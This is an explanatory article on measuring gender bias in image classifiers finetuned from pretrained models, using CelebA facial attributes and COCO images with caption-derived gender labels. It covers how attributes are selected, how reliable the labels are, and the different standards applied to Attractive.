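# Measuring gender bias in pretrained image classifiers with CelebA and COCO

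## What the audit measures and what the two datasets contain

A gender-bias audit of an image classifier compares the mistakes the classifier makes on pictures of women with those it makes on pictures of men. An audit of a pretrained model, one already trained on a large dataset, tests whether the model carries a bias into the new classifiers that people build from it. This matters because many developers have too few images to train a good model from scratch, so they download an existing one and adapt it.

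Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, ran an audit of this kind. One of their classifiers detects bags under the eyes. They built it from MoCo, a model pretrained on photographs without human labels, by training it further on 1,024 celebrity portraits. The finished classifier reported eyebags on people who had none, and it did so much more often for men than for women: the two error rates lay 46 percentage points apart. A gap of that size would arise if, say, it flagged 10 of every 100 women without eyebags and 56 of every 100 men. (When they explain their measure, Wang and Russakovsky imagine the opposite mistake, too many eyebags reported on women. The measured error fell on men, as one would expect, since men made up 80% of the people with eyebags in the portraits they used.)

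Adapting MoCo in this way is called finetuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset for a specific task. That task, here eyebag detection, is called the downstream task. At each step, the model outputs a score for a portrait, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights so that the score moves closer to the human label. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted every weight, while other researchers freeze most of the model and train only the last part.

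A false positive is a "yes" when the correct answer is "no". Here, it means the classifier reports eyebags on a face that has none. The false positive rate is the share of faces without eyebags that the classifier flags, and auditors compute it separately for women and men.

The gap comes from a spurious correlation between gender and eyebags. Most people with eyebags in the finetuning portraits were men, so a classifier could reduce its training error by scoring men higher, regardless of how the skin under their eyes looked. This shortcut fails on every man without eyebags. It is easier to learn when the pretrained model's features already separate men from women sharply.

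### Why auditors test the finetuned classifier

Researchers can also check for bias with less computation by examining a pretrained model's features, the list of numbers it converts each picture into. For instance, they can measure how strongly the features encode gender. This requires no finetuning and no choice of task, but it doesn't show whether the bias affects predictions. A classifier's final layer weights the features by how useful they are for the task. If gender doesn't help with the task, finetuning can leave the gender-related features with almost no weight, and if it updates every layer, it can also change the features themselves.

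Wang and Russakovsky observe that people often treat the effect of bias in pretrained features as obvious but disagree about what it is. Some argue that biased features must produce biased classifiers, others that the finetuning data will overwrite whatever the model learned earlier. Research on language models gives the second view some support. Researchers measured bias in word embeddings (the numerical representations of words) and in the systems built on them, and found little correlation between the two.

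For images, the most direct evidence comes from a model that Wang and Russakovsky deliberately made biased. They trained it from scratch only to tell women from men, then finetuned it on 1,024 images for each of 11 facial attributes. For comparison, they finetuned three other models, which had been trained to recognise hats, bangs and chubbiness respectively. The gender-trained model led to a larger error gap than the most biased comparison model on four of the 11 attributes, but not on the other seven. Inspecting its features would have suggested the same risk of bias for all 11.

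Hadi Salman and colleagues, by contrast, found settings in which a pretrained model's bias survived even though the downstream data did not contain it. Wang and Russakovsky think this probably happened because Salman's group froze some of the layers. If they are right, the same pretrained model can be harmless or harmful depending on the finetuning method, which is one more reason to test the finished classifier.

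Downstream testing has its own drawbacks. An error gap can come from the finetuning data as easily as from the pretrained model, so auditors have to finetune several models on the same pictures and compare them. The result also holds only for the tasks tested, so finding no gap for eyeglasses is weak evidence that there is none for eyebags. And since an error is a disagreement between the classifier and a human label, the results depend on how people labelled the pictures.

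### CelebA

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, introduced CelebA as training data for a system that predicts facial traits. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, give its exact size as 202,599 images of 10,177 people, with 40 yes/no attributes for each image. That makes about 20 images per person and a little over eight million labels. The images show celebrities, and Liu and colleagues note that professional photographers took them. The recommended split keeps all images of one person in the same part of the data, so researchers test a classifier only on people who do not appear in its training images.

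Some attributes are easy to see, such as Eyeglasses, Wearing Hat and Blond Hair. Others require judgement, such as Attractive, Big Nose and Young. "Male" is one of the 40 attributes, which leaves 39 possible downstream tasks. CelebA is popular in fairness research because it offers so many possible tasks and already includes a gender label. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed 558 fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found that 16 used CelebA, making it the seventh most used dataset. Nine datasets were used in ten or more articles, and CelebA was the only image dataset among them.

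How the labels were produced is much less clear. Liu and colleagues say only that a "professional labeling company" supplied them. They published no instructions, so an outsider cannot tell how large a nose had to be to count as big, or whether glasses pushed up into the hair counted as Eyeglasses. Wu and colleagues note that the dataset also came with no estimate of its accuracy, and their own checks found high error rates for several attributes.

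*Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017) reports a few more details from an email exchange with Ziwei Liu. The labellers were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China, and the work took three months. The paper estimates that they labelled about 70 images an hour, making some 50 decisions a minute. If one person labelled each picture, the other figures imply a much slower pace. Each labeller would have had about 4,050 images, or fewer than six an hour over 90 eight-hour days. A pace of 70 an hour would mean that about a dozen people labelled every picture.

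The labellers were a small group of young adults from one country, and they judged celebrities from around the world. Their background may matter a good deal for Attractive or Young, but it probably matters little for Eyeglasses.

### COCO

COCO, short for Common Objects in Context, contains 328,000 images of everyday scenes, with an average of 7.7 labelled objects in each. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014, *Microsoft COCO*) wanted pictures in which objects appear as they do in ordinary life, partly hidden and surrounded by other things. Because a search for "dog" tends to return a large dog in the middle of the frame, they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car", which brought up more cluttered pictures, mostly by amateurs.

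COCO's object categories came from existing lists and from children aged four to eight, who were asked to name everything they could see indoors and outdoors. The dataset's creators then voted on the 272 candidates and kept 91. The 2014 release covers 80 of these, and audits use those 80. Hats, shoes and eyeglasses are among the 11 left out, so an eyeglasses task is possible in CelebA but not in COCO. Typical COCO tasks are chair, dining table, cup and handbag.

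Lin and colleagues documented their labelling far better than CelebA's makers did. Eight crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marked the categories they found in each image. If at least one of them marked a category, it passed to later stages, where workers located and outlined the individual objects and could reject the category.

"Person" is one of the 80 categories, but COCO has no label for a person's gender. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, collected five captions for every image, each from a different crowd worker. The instructions told workers to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details, give people no proper names and write at least eight words. The instructions did not mention gender, so a worker who wrote "a man" instead of "a person" chose to. Auditors later use such words to infer a gender label. They can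 do this only for the 123,287 training and validation images, because Chen and colleagues kept the test captions private.

Gender is also harder for a model to detect in COCO than in CelebA. A CelebA image shows one face, usually from the front and filling much of the frame. In COCO the person may be small, turned away or one of several. Wang and Russakovsky attribute the less regular trends they found in COCO to these noisier gender cues.

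### What CelebA's "Male" label means

CelebA labels gender with a yes-or-no attribute called "Male". Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, point out that this could refer to sex assigned at birth, gender identity, or gender expression, by which they mean gender as other people perceive it. They assume the last, because the labels came from a company whose staff worked from images. That seems right, since a photograph shows hair, make-up, clothing and the shape of a face, none of which settles a person's sex assigned at birth or gender identity. However, the people in the pictures are famous, so a labeller who recognised an actor may have relied on public knowledge instead of appearance.

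The same column goes by different names in different papers:

| Paper | Name for the "Male" column |
|---|---|
| Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness GAN* | gender |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | gender expression |
| *CAT* (2022) | sex |
| *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022) | gender |
| Wang and Russakovsky | gender |
| Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* | perceived sex |

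All six used the same yes/no values, so a result "by sex" and a result "by gender" on CelebA concern the same groups of pictures. But "sex" suggests a biological fact and "gender" can suggest an identity, and nobody checked either. Sattigeri and colleagues, whose method generates less biased training data, said they would use the label without discussing the social construction of gender or the column's name. Later papers tend to be more careful. Park and He, for example, treat the values as perceived binary categories that other people assigned from appearance. "Gender label" works as a general term as long as it carries that meaning.

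Wang and Russakovsky, like most users of CelebA, put every image labelled "not Male" into the group Women. Faces that the labellers were unsure about therefore ended up in one group or the other, and Park and He note that CelebA's documentation does not explain how the labellers resolved ambiguous cases. *CAT*, which proposes a method for making facial attribute classifiers fairer, counts 94,509 female and 68,261 male images in the training set, so women make up 58% of it.

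A binary label assigned by others leaves out non-binary people and may be wrong for anyone whose gender a stranger misjudged from appearance. Wang and Russakovsky acknowledge that treating gender as binary "harmfully alienates and erases different communities", and say they do so because other annotations are scarce. Adding a third option does not by itself solve the measurement problem. *FACET* (2023), a benchmark for testing the fairness of vision systems, lets annotators record a person's perceived gender presentation as non-binary, but that label is still a stranger's impression. Annotators used it for 95 people, compared with roughly 10,000 whom they saw as more stereotypically female and 33,000 as more stereotypically male. With 95 people, a measured error rate of 10% has a margin of about six percentage points in either direction, which is too wide to detect anything but large gaps.

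Perceived gender is a reasonable way to form the groups for the audit's narrow purpose. The gender labels and the classifier's predictions are both based only on appearance, so if the classifier relies on visual signs of gender, its errors should differ between people the labellers perceived as women and those they perceived as men. The comparison cannot show how well the classifier works for transgender people, because neither dataset identifies them.

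### The steps of the audit

With both datasets, the auditors proceed in roughly this order:

1. Choose facial attributes in CelebA that gender does not define.
2. Check that the labels for those attributes are accurate for women and for men.
3. Derive gender labels for COCO images from their captions.
4. Choose COCO objects that appear often enough with both groups.
5. Finetune several pretrained models on the same images and compute the difference in false positive rates.
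6. Compare the results across attributes and objects.
7. Test whether something other than gender, such as the background, explains the difference.

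## Choosing facial attributes that are not defined by gender

The audit looks for classifiers that use gender as a shortcut, so it needs attributes that are not defined by gender. Moustaches are unsuitable because men are in fact more likely to have them, and a classifier that scores men higher has learned this. Eyeglasses are a better choice, since a classifier that scores men higher whether or not they are wearing glasses has only learned who tends to wear them in the training images. CelebA has 39 attributes besides Male, and many are harder to judge by this criterion than moustaches and eyeglasses.

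Wang and Russakovsky started with a grouping of facial attributes that Ramaswamy and colleagues had made to test whether computer-generated training images could make attribute classifiers less biased. They excluded three more attributes and used the remaining 11 as downstream tasks.

### From 39 attributes to 11

| Left after the cut | Attributes removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 5 o'Clock Shadow, Bald, Blurry, Double Chin, Goatee, Heavy Makeup, Mustache, No Beard, Rosy Cheeks, Sideburns, Wearing Lipstick, Wearing Necklace, Wearing Necktie | Mostly too rare or too common among women or men |
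| 20 | Big Lips, Big Nose, Oval Face, Pale Skin, Straight Hair, Wavy Hair | Inconsistent labels |
| 14 | Arched Eyebrows, Attractive, Bushy Eyebrows, Pointy Nose, Receding Hairline, Young | A labelling standard that seems to depend on gender |
| 11 | Wearing Hat, Bangs, Chubby | Needed for the comparison models |

In the first cut, Ramaswamy and colleagues kept an attribute only if 1% to 99% of the women and 1% to 99% of the men had it. This removed all five facial-hair attributes. Estimating an error rate requires examples, and in a set of 1,024 portraits, an attribute that fewer than 1% of women have would appear on a handful of women at most.

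They give separate reasons for two of the 13 removals. They removed Blurry because it had too few positive images, at about 5%, and Wearing Necklace because their image generator worked with cropped faces that did not show the neck. Wang and Russakovsky did not use that generator but also excluded Wearing Necklace.

The two papers describe this first cut differently. Wang and Russakovsky say that the 26 attributes have a positive rate between 5% and 95%, and *Through a fair looking-glass* also gives a 5% minimum. That minimum can't have produced the list, because three of the 26 fall below it in the training set: Gray Hair (4.2%), Pale Skin (4.3%) and Wearing Hat (4.9%). The 1% rule does fit, because the published counts and the share of women in the training set show that all 26 attributes reach about 1% in both groups, though Gray Hair barely does among women. Anyone repeating the audit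 with a 5% cutoff would lose one task (Gray Hair) and one comparison model (Wearing Hat).

Ramaswamy and colleagues made the next two cuts by eye. They looked at sets of examples and called an attribute inconsistently labelled if they often disagreed with the labels and could not tell positive from negative examples. As an illustration, they print six pictures of hair, three labelled straight and three labelled not straight. For Big Nose, a few cases were clear, but most noses were in between, and the researchers believe different labellers marked these differently. Big Lips had the same problem.

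They called an attribute gender-dependent if the labellers seemed to judge women and men by different standards. Their example is Young, for which they show three men labelled young who look much older than three women labelled not young.

Their description does not say how many pictures they examined or how much disagreement was too much, so another team could reasonably have kept a different set of attributes. Some of the attributes they kept look doubtful. Narrow Eyes, Chubby and High Cheekbones seem to require as much judgement as Big Nose. Park and He found a correlation of 0.68 between High Cheekbones and Smiling, which suggests that labellers were partly responding to how a smile lifts the cheeks.

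Finally, Wang and Russakovsky excluded hats, bangs and chubbiness from the downstream tasks because they had reserved these attributes for their three comparison models. Using an attribute for both would have given one of those models an advantage. They chose these attributes because they differ in salience, meaning how easily a model learns them.

The 11 tasks that remain are far from balanced. The correlation level, the share of images with the attribute that are labelled women, runs from 14% to 97%:

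| Attribute | Correlation level |
|---|---|
| Gray Hair | 14% |
| Eyeglasses | 20% |
| Bags Under Eyes | 29% |
| Black Hair | 48% |
| Narrow Eyes | 56% |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 63% |
| Smiling | 65% |
| Brown Hair | 69% |
| High Cheekbones | 72% |
| Blond Hair | 94% |
| Wearing Earrings | 97% |

Women make up 58% of the training images, so an attribute that is equally common in women and men would have a correlation level of 58%, not 50%. Narrow Eyes has the correlation level closest to 58%.

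### What "gender-independent" means

Ramaswamy and colleagues call an attribute "gender-independent" if the labellers appear to have applied the same standard to everyone, and they point out that such attributes can still correlate with gender. The term, or a looser phrase such as "not sex-linked", is easily misread as a claim that the attribute is equally common in women and men, or that it has nothing to do with biological sex.

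Earrings are a good example. About 31% of the women in the training set have the label, compared with only about 1% of the men. But the label means the same thing for both, and biology doesn't determine who wears earrings, so a classifier could do this task perfectly by looking only at ears.

The Young attribute in CelebA is not defined by gender, since women and men age at the same rate in years. But 89% of the women are labelled Young, compared with 63% of the men, and the examples suggest that labellers used different age cutoffs for the two groups.

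Facial hair is linked to biological sex and extremely unequal between men and women, but there is no obvious sign that labellers used a different standard for a woman's moustache than for a man's. Mustache might have counted as gender-independent if the labelling standard were the only criterion. The rarity rule removed it, along with Double Chin, an attribute that gender does not define in any sense.

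Wang and Russakovsky summarise the 14 gender-independent attributes as those that "look the same between people of different genders". This wording shifts the meaning slightly, from how annotators labelled the pictures to how the people in them look. For an audit based on errors, the labelling matters more because the labels determine what counts as an error.

Suppose that labellers call women young up to the age of 35 and men young up to 45. A classifier that does not use gender and labels everyone young up to 40 will wrongly label women aged 36 to 40 as young, but will never make that mistake for men. An auditor would find a gap in false positives and suspect gender bias. A second classifier predicts the person's gender and then applies the matching cutoff. It makes no errors, so the auditor would find no gap. If the aim is to catch classifiers that rely on gender, the score ranks these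 two in the wrong order.

Borderline attributes matter for the same reason. Bags Under Eyes is on the list of 11, and about 35% of the men have the label, compared with 10% of the women. The men may have had more visible eyebags, or make-up and retouching may have hidden them on the women. Or the labellers may have marked eyebags more readily on men, in which case the attribute is gender-dependent and some of the error gap comes from the labels. Looking through examples gives only weak evidence about which explanation is right.

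### How the choice of attributes changes the score

Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a baseline classifier for each of the 26 attributes, before applying their own method. They started from a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, and finetuned it on the full CelebA training set. The averages for the three categories, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

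| Category | Difference in false negative rates (percentage points) | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistently labelled (6) | 21.5 ± 4.4 | 2.1 ± 0.6 |
| Gender-dependent (6) | 25.7 ± 3.5 | 2.3 ± 0.5 |
| Gender-independent (14) | 16.7 ± 5.0 | 0.3 ± 0.6 |

A false negative is a missed attribute, such as a "no" for a person who has grey hair. The middle column gives the size of the gap in false negatives between women and men. Bias amplification measures how much a classifier's predictions exaggerate the labels' existing link between gender and the attribute.

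The gap in false negatives is clearly larger for gender-dependent attributes than for gender-independent ones, though the two intervals nearly overlap (22.2 to 29.2 and 11.7 to 21.7). Inconsistently labelled attributes lie between them, with error bars too wide to separate them from either. The result is stronger for bias amplification, where the two excluded categories, gender-dependent and inconsistently labelled, differ negligibly from each other and are both well above the gender-independent one, whose interval includes zero. An auditor who used only the 14 gender-independent attributes would therefore conclude that these classifiers barely amplify bias, despite the amplification measured on the other 12.

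The intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because they come from resampling the data and don't account for the choice of attributes. Two of the categories contain only six attributes, so a gap 24 points smaller for one attribute would lower the category's average by four points.

On average, the excluded attributes are distributed at least as evenly as the gender-independent ones. The larger group's share of the positive images for each attribute averages 74% for the gender-independent attributes, 74% for the gender-dependent ones and 71% for the inconsistently labelled ones. Something other than average imbalance must therefore explain the larger gaps. Shifting or unclear labelling standards are a plausible explanation, though these attributes may also be harder to recognise.

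*OxonFair* (2024), which presents a toolkit for making classifiers fairer, includes a similar baseline for the same 26 attributes, but with a single network that predicts all of them at once. The gaps in false negatives were almost the same as before: 16.5 points for gender-independent attributes, 21.9 for inconsistently labelled ones and 26.4 for gender-dependent ones. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on one training run, although both baselines use the same images, labels and sorting of attributes.

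Some results in *CAT* show that the choice of attributes matters even when the classifiers stay the same. The paper sorts all 40 attributes by a different rule. It begins with a classifier trained on equal numbers of women and men and counts an attribute as unbiased if average precision, a measure of classification performance, differs by less than 5% between the groups. It sets aside masculine and feminine attributes and calls the rest non-sex-related but bias-inducing. This group includes Big Nose, Wavy Hair and Pale Skin, which Ramaswamy and colleagues had found inconsistently labelled, and Pointy Nose, which they had found gender-dependent.

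For nine attributes in the group, the baseline classifier's gap in false negatives averages 23.4 points. Only four of the nine are on the gender-independent list (Chubby, Blond Hair, Bags Under Eyes and High Cheekbones). Those four average 17.6 points, and the other five average 28.0. The rule in *CAT* also selects attributes partly because the classifier performed unevenly on them, which tends to raise the average.

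Another experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues supports this sorting of attributes. Their image generator turns a list of numbers into a face, and they drew a boundary in the space of these lists between faces with an attribute and faces without it. They tried one boundary for all faces, then separate boundaries for women and men. If labellers applied the same standard to both, the separate boundaries should nearly coincide and improve little on the single one.

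The results for classifiers trained with the resulting images roughly matched this expectation. Separate boundaries hardly changed the gap for gender-independent attributes (13.9 to 13.1 points). For gender-dependent attributes, the gap fell from 21.4 to 17.2 points and bias amplification fell from 1.5 to 0.4. The error bars overlap for the gaps but not for bias amplification.

### "Attractive" as a label with two standards

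Park and He studied one of the excluded attributes in detail, asking whether the Attractive label in CelebA goes with different features in women than in men. This is separate from asking who gets the label more often, since labellers could give it to women more often and still accept a narrower range of looks in them.

They first measured how often the other 39 attributes, Male included, occur together across the whole dataset, and grouped them into seven clusters. They then assigned each picture to the cluster that it matched best, meaning the one with the largest share of its attributes present. Finally, they fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes/no outcomes, to estimate how the chance of being labelled Attractive varied by cluster and whether the variation differed between women and men. Converted to percentages, their coefficients give:

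| Attributes in the cluster | Women labelled Attractive | Men labelled Attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Make-up, jewellery, Smiling, Young and others (16 attributes) | 75% | 28% |
| Pale Skin | 78% | 50% |
| Black Hair, Straight Hair, Bushy Eyebrows | 64% | 39% |
| Brown Hair, Bangs | 60% | 40% |
| Wearing Hat | 35% | 14% |
| Narrow Eyes, Blurry | 27% | 10% |
| Facial hair, signs of ageing, body size, Eyeglasses, Wearing Necktie, Male and others (14 attributes) | 6% | 10% |

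Women are more likely than men to have the label in every cluster except the last, but the difference between the top and bottom clusters is much larger for women. Their odds of having the label (the number who have it divided by the number who don't) are about 2% as high in the bottom cluster as in the top one, compared with 28% for men. Park and He estimate that the drop is 13 times as steep for women, with a 95% interval from 6 to 28.

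This main contrast rests on very few images of women. The published coefficient and its standard error imply that the bottom cluster held only about 120, of which roughly seven were labelled Attractive. The analysis also does not account for repeated images of the same person, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty. Park and He note that the data are sparse. The pattern persisted when they left Male out of the clustering, but only 255 of the 21,030 images in the corresponding cluster were of women.

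The women and men within a cluster may also look quite different from each other. A woman might match the bottom cluster because she has glasses, grey hair and a double chin, and a man because he has a goatee and sideburns. Park and He therefore do not claim that labellers would judge two otherwise identical faces differently because of gender.

The clusters in the middle of the table give more precise estimates. With Brown Hair and Bangs, for example, women have the label less often than in the top cluster, and men have it more often. Park and He also trained separate models for women and men to predict Attractive from the other labels. Smiling, Oval Face and Wearing Lipstick generally raised the prediction for women and lowered it for men. Chubby lowered it for women but left it about the same or slightly higher for men.

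Together, these results are consistent with a double standard and support the decision to call Attractive gender-dependent. To show that the double standard exists, researchers would need to compare faces that differ only in perceived gender.

### Whether to audit these attributes anyway

Leaving out Attractive and Young makes the audit's score easier to interpret, but it also removes tasks where a biased classifier could do serious harm. A photo app that misses someone's glasses is a nuisance, whereas software that ranks faces by attractiveness, or labels women as old at a younger age than men, applies a social judgement to everyone whose picture it processes. If auditors test only attributes with uncontroversial labels, they may approve a model that people then use for more sensitive tasks.

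But comparing error rates is a poor way to find this harm. Park and He point out that a model can reproduce the double standard by predicting the labels accurately. Accuracy also reveals little about how well their own image classifier predicts the Attractive label. It was right for 92% of the men labelled not Young, its best result for any group of that kind, but its average precision for them was only 0.40, the worst. Few of these men have the Attractive label, so a classifier can be right most of the time by predicting that none of them do.

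Closing the gap in errors does not solve the problem either. The *OxonFair* toolkit effectively sets separate decision thresholds for women and men, which reduced the gap in false negatives on gender-dependent attributes from 26.4 points to 3.9. This would be a clear improvement for an attribute like eyeglasses, but for Attractive it means that the classifier recognises the women and the men whom the labellers considered attractive at about the same rate. Any double standard in the labels remains, and separate thresholds may even help the classifier match it.

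*Through a fair looking-glass* repeats the three categories and lists Attractive as gender-dependent, but still uses it as the target. In the training images, 68% of women and 28% of men have the label. The paper treats this gap as bias against men, and its method alters the images so that a classifier's predictions depend less on gender. This independence can be measured without trusting the labels, by comparing the rate of positive predictions in each group. However, the paper also measures accuracy against those labels, and Park and He's results suggest that a higher rate for women is not simply an advantage.

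On balance, Wang and Russakovsky were right to exclude these attributes. They wanted to know whether a pretrained model makes a classifier rely on gender when it shouldn't, and they couldn't test that with labels whose standards differ by gender. Auditors who care about attractiveness or age judgements should examine the labels directly, as Park and He did. Because of the exclusion, we can infer little about the other attributes from results for 11 fairly neutral ones. Wang and Russakovsky acknowledge a similar limit, noting that stereotypical representations, for instance, would probably carry over differently from pretrained models.

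### How later papers reused the list

The list changed slightly as later researchers reused it. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested whether fairness methods help the group with more errors or just make the classifier worse for everyone. They credit Ramaswamy and colleagues for the gender-independent attributes but name only 13 of the 14, omitting Wearing Earrings without giving a reason. Manzoor and Rattani (2024) used the same 13 in *FineFACE*, a method that combines fine detail with the overall structure of a face, and cited Zietlow's paper.

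Leaving Earrings out of the average probably makes classifiers look a little fairer. It has the highest correlation level on the list, and it is one of the four attributes on which Wang and Russakovsky's gender-trained model produced a larger gap.

*OxonFair* returned to all 14 attributes, but its main comparison table combines its own results, averaged over 14 attributes, with scores copied from Zietlow and colleagues, averaged over 13. The caption describes them all as covering 14. The effect on the comparison may be small. Similar baseline classifiers had a gap in false negatives of 15.2 points over 13 attributes in the earlier paper and 16.5 over 14 in the later one, and the training settings also differed.

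A larger change to the list has a larger effect. In another experiment, Zietlow and colleagues selected attributes only by group size, requiring that women with the attribute, women without it, men with it and men without it each make up at least 0.3% of the images. This left 32 attributes. A list of 32 in their appendix brings back Heavy Makeup and Wearing Lipstick and includes Attractive and Young, but still has no facial hair attributes. Their baseline's gap averaged 22.0 points over the 32 attributes, compared with 12.5 over the 13, although they chose the final models slightly differently in the two experiments.

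Park and He's 2026 audit drops the three categories. It uses all 40 attributes, including those that the earlier papers had removed as rare or inconsistent, because its purpose is to explain the labels themselves. This works for describing patterns in how people labelled the pictures, but it also produces clusters like Narrow Eyes and Blurry, which correlate at only 0.07 and have no obvious connection.

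## Checking whether the attribute labels can be trusted

Ramaswamy and colleagues kept 14 attributes as gender-independent partly because the labels seemed "reasonably consistent" when they looked through examples. Wu and colleagues tested the labels more systematically. They asked two people to label the same faces, compared the labels CelebA gives to copies of the same photograph, and checked samples of labels for mistakes. The two annotators reached 95% agreement on only five of the 14 attributes, and CelebA's labels for some of those five contain many errors.

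Labelling errors affect the bias score. If a labeller missed an earring that the classifier detected, the audit counts the classifier's correct prediction as a false positive.

### Two people labelling 1,000 faces

In the first test, two annotators independently labelled the same 1,000 randomly chosen CelebA images for all 40 attributes, working from cropped faces. They disagreed about Eyeglasses on three images, all showing glasses pushed up onto the head. Most of their 14 disagreements about hats concerned scarves, visors and other head coverings. Written definitions would probably have settled these cases, but High Cheekbones, where they disagreed on 512 images, would have been harder to define.

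Annotators are more likely to agree by chance when an attribute is rare. Two people who labelled pictures at random, each saying "yes" to grey hair 4% of the time, would still agree on about 92% of them. The annotators' 96% agreement on Gray Hair is therefore weaker evidence that the labels are reliable than the same figure would be for a common attribute.

### Copies of the same photograph

The second test uses CelebA's own labels and corrects for rarity. Some photographs appear in the dataset more than once, often with different brightness or other edits, because several websites had published them. Wu and colleagues used face recognition software to find very similar images of the same person, then removed by hand the pairs that were different photographs, such as two shots taken moments apart. This left 5,068 pairs of duplicates, whose labels should match.

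To correct for chance, they compared the number of pairs with different labels to the number expected from random labelling. If a share p of the faces have an attribute, two random labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The inconsistency score is therefore:

score = pairs that differ ÷ (all pairs × 2p(1 − p))

A score of 0 means that the labels always match, and 1 means that they differ as often as random labels would. For Bags Under Eyes, 454 of the 5,068 pairs differ, and about 26% of the faces have the label. Random labels would differ in 2 × 0.26 × 0.74, or about 39%, of the pairs, which is roughly 1,970. Dividing 454 by 1,970 gives 0.23. (In the text, Wu and colleagues describe the denominator as the pairs expected to agree, but their published scores only work out if it is the pairs expected to differ.)

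The correction can reverse a ranking. Fewer pairs differ on Gray Hair (49) than on Smiling (196), but Gray Hair has the worse score because it is much rarer.

| Gender-independent attribute | Annotator disagreements per 1,000 images | Inconsistency score across duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 0.022 |
| Wearing Hat | 14 | 0.045 |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 17 | 0.070 |
| Gray Hair | 37 | 0.096 |
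| Wearing Earrings | 50 | 0.204 |
| Blond Hair | 101 | 0.083 |
| Chubby | 110 | 0.240 |
| Smiling | 141 | 0.077 |
| Bangs | 150 | 0.083 |
| Black Hair | 232 | 0.144 |
| Bags Under Eyes | 284 | 0.230 |
| Brown Hair | 284 | 0.226 |
| Narrow Eyes | 394 | 0.265 |
| High Cheekbones | 512 | 0.136 |

The first five attributes reach 95% agreement, though Wearing Earrings barely does. Wang and Russakovsky reserved one of the five, Wearing Hat, for a comparison model, so four of their 11 downstream tasks meet this standard.

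The two tests only roughly support the sorting that Ramaswamy and colleagues did by eye. The 14 attributes they kept have an average inconsistency score of 0.14, compared with 0.22 for the six they rejected as inconsistently labelled. But Narrow Eyes, which they kept, does worse on both tests than Straight Hair, which they rejected (369 disagreements and 0.258). Black Hair and Big Nose have similar results on both tests (Big Nose has 286 disagreements and a score of 0.157), although Wang and Russakovsky give Black Hair as an example of a consistently labelled attribute and Big Nose as an example of an inconsistent one.

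### Consistent labels with an unclear meaning

Labels can be consistent even when other people don't recognise their meaning, as with High Cheekbones. The two annotators disagreed on about half the faces, yet CelebA's labels differ in only 343 of the 5,068 duplicate pairs, a moderate score of 0.136. If the original labellers had been guessing, about half the pairs would differ.

The labellers may have followed a rule that outsiders cannot recover, perhaps one that counted cheeks raised by a smile as high cheekbones, which would fit the correlation with Smiling that Park and He found. The same person may also have often labelled both copies of a photograph. The labels would then match even if each labeller had their own idea of a high cheekbone, and the duplicate test would make the labels of every attribute look more consistent than they are.

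The 512 disagreements do not prove that the annotators were guessing either, because they may have applied different standards. If a lenient annotator said "yes" to 80% of faces and a strict one said "yes" to 30%, they would disagree on at least half the images even if they ranked all the faces in the same order.

An unknown labelling rule is a serious problem for an audit. A classifier can learn to predict the High Cheekbones label quite well, but when it gives a "false positive" on a woman's face, nobody can tell whether the classifier is wrong about her cheekbones or the labeller treated her smile differently.

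People agree about what an earring is, but CelebA's labels for Wearing Earrings are less consistent than those for High Cheekbones. Labellers probably overlooked earrings that were small or partly hidden by hair, and rechecking the images can correct these mistakes.

### Errors mostly in one direction

For the third test, Wu and colleagues took the 12 attributes on which their annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time. For each attribute, they sampled at least 500 images labelled "true" in CelebA and at least 500 labelled "false". Two people labelled every image and settled their disagreements by discussion. The team treated their final labels as correct.

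Lu and Zhong (2024), in *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, used LLaVA-NeXT, an open model that answers questions about images, to label 1,000 CelebA pictures for all 40 attributes. Two human reviewers then labelled the cases where the model and CelebA disagreed. The number of times they sided with the model gives a low estimate of CelebA's errors, since nobody checked the labels that the model agreed with.

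The table gives both results for the five gender-independent attributes in the third test. The overall rate is based on the errors Wu and colleagues found, weighted by how common each label is in CelebA.

| Attribute | Wrong "false" labels | Wrong "true" labels | Wrong overall | Wrong according to Lu and Zhong's reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 0.4% | 3.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Wearing Hat | 1.0% | 5.8% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
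| Gray Hair | 3.8% | 17.0% | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| Wearing Earrings | 8.1% | 17.0% | 9.7% | 9.0% |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 20.9% | 1.6% | 11.6% | 10.0% |

The last two columns agree closely even though different people checked different samples, so the high error rates are unlikely to reflect only the first team's personal standards.

For most of these attributes, a "true" label is more likely to be wrong than a "false" one. The facial-hair attributes and Bald, which the audit does not use, are worse. For Goatee, 57% of the "true" labels are wrong, and for Bald, 43% are. Some of the earring errors may come from cropping. If the original labellers saw the whole photograph, they could have marked an earring that the crop cuts off. But cropping cannot explain why 8% of the "false" labels are on faces with an earring visible in the crop.

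For Mouth Slightly Open, by contrast, about 20% of the "false" labels are wrong. Wu and colleagues report this in their table and main text, but in their abstract they assign the error rate to the "true" labels. The abstract must be mistaken, because their corrections reduced the number of images labelled "false" from 104,657 to 73,704.

These errors look systematic. If they were random, no classifier could match more than about 88% of the original labels, but four networks that Wu and colleagues trained on those labels matched about 94% of them in the test set. The networks must have learned some of the "errors" as a pattern. Their accuracy fell to about 86% on corrected test labels. The original labellers may have required a wider opening before they called a mouth open.

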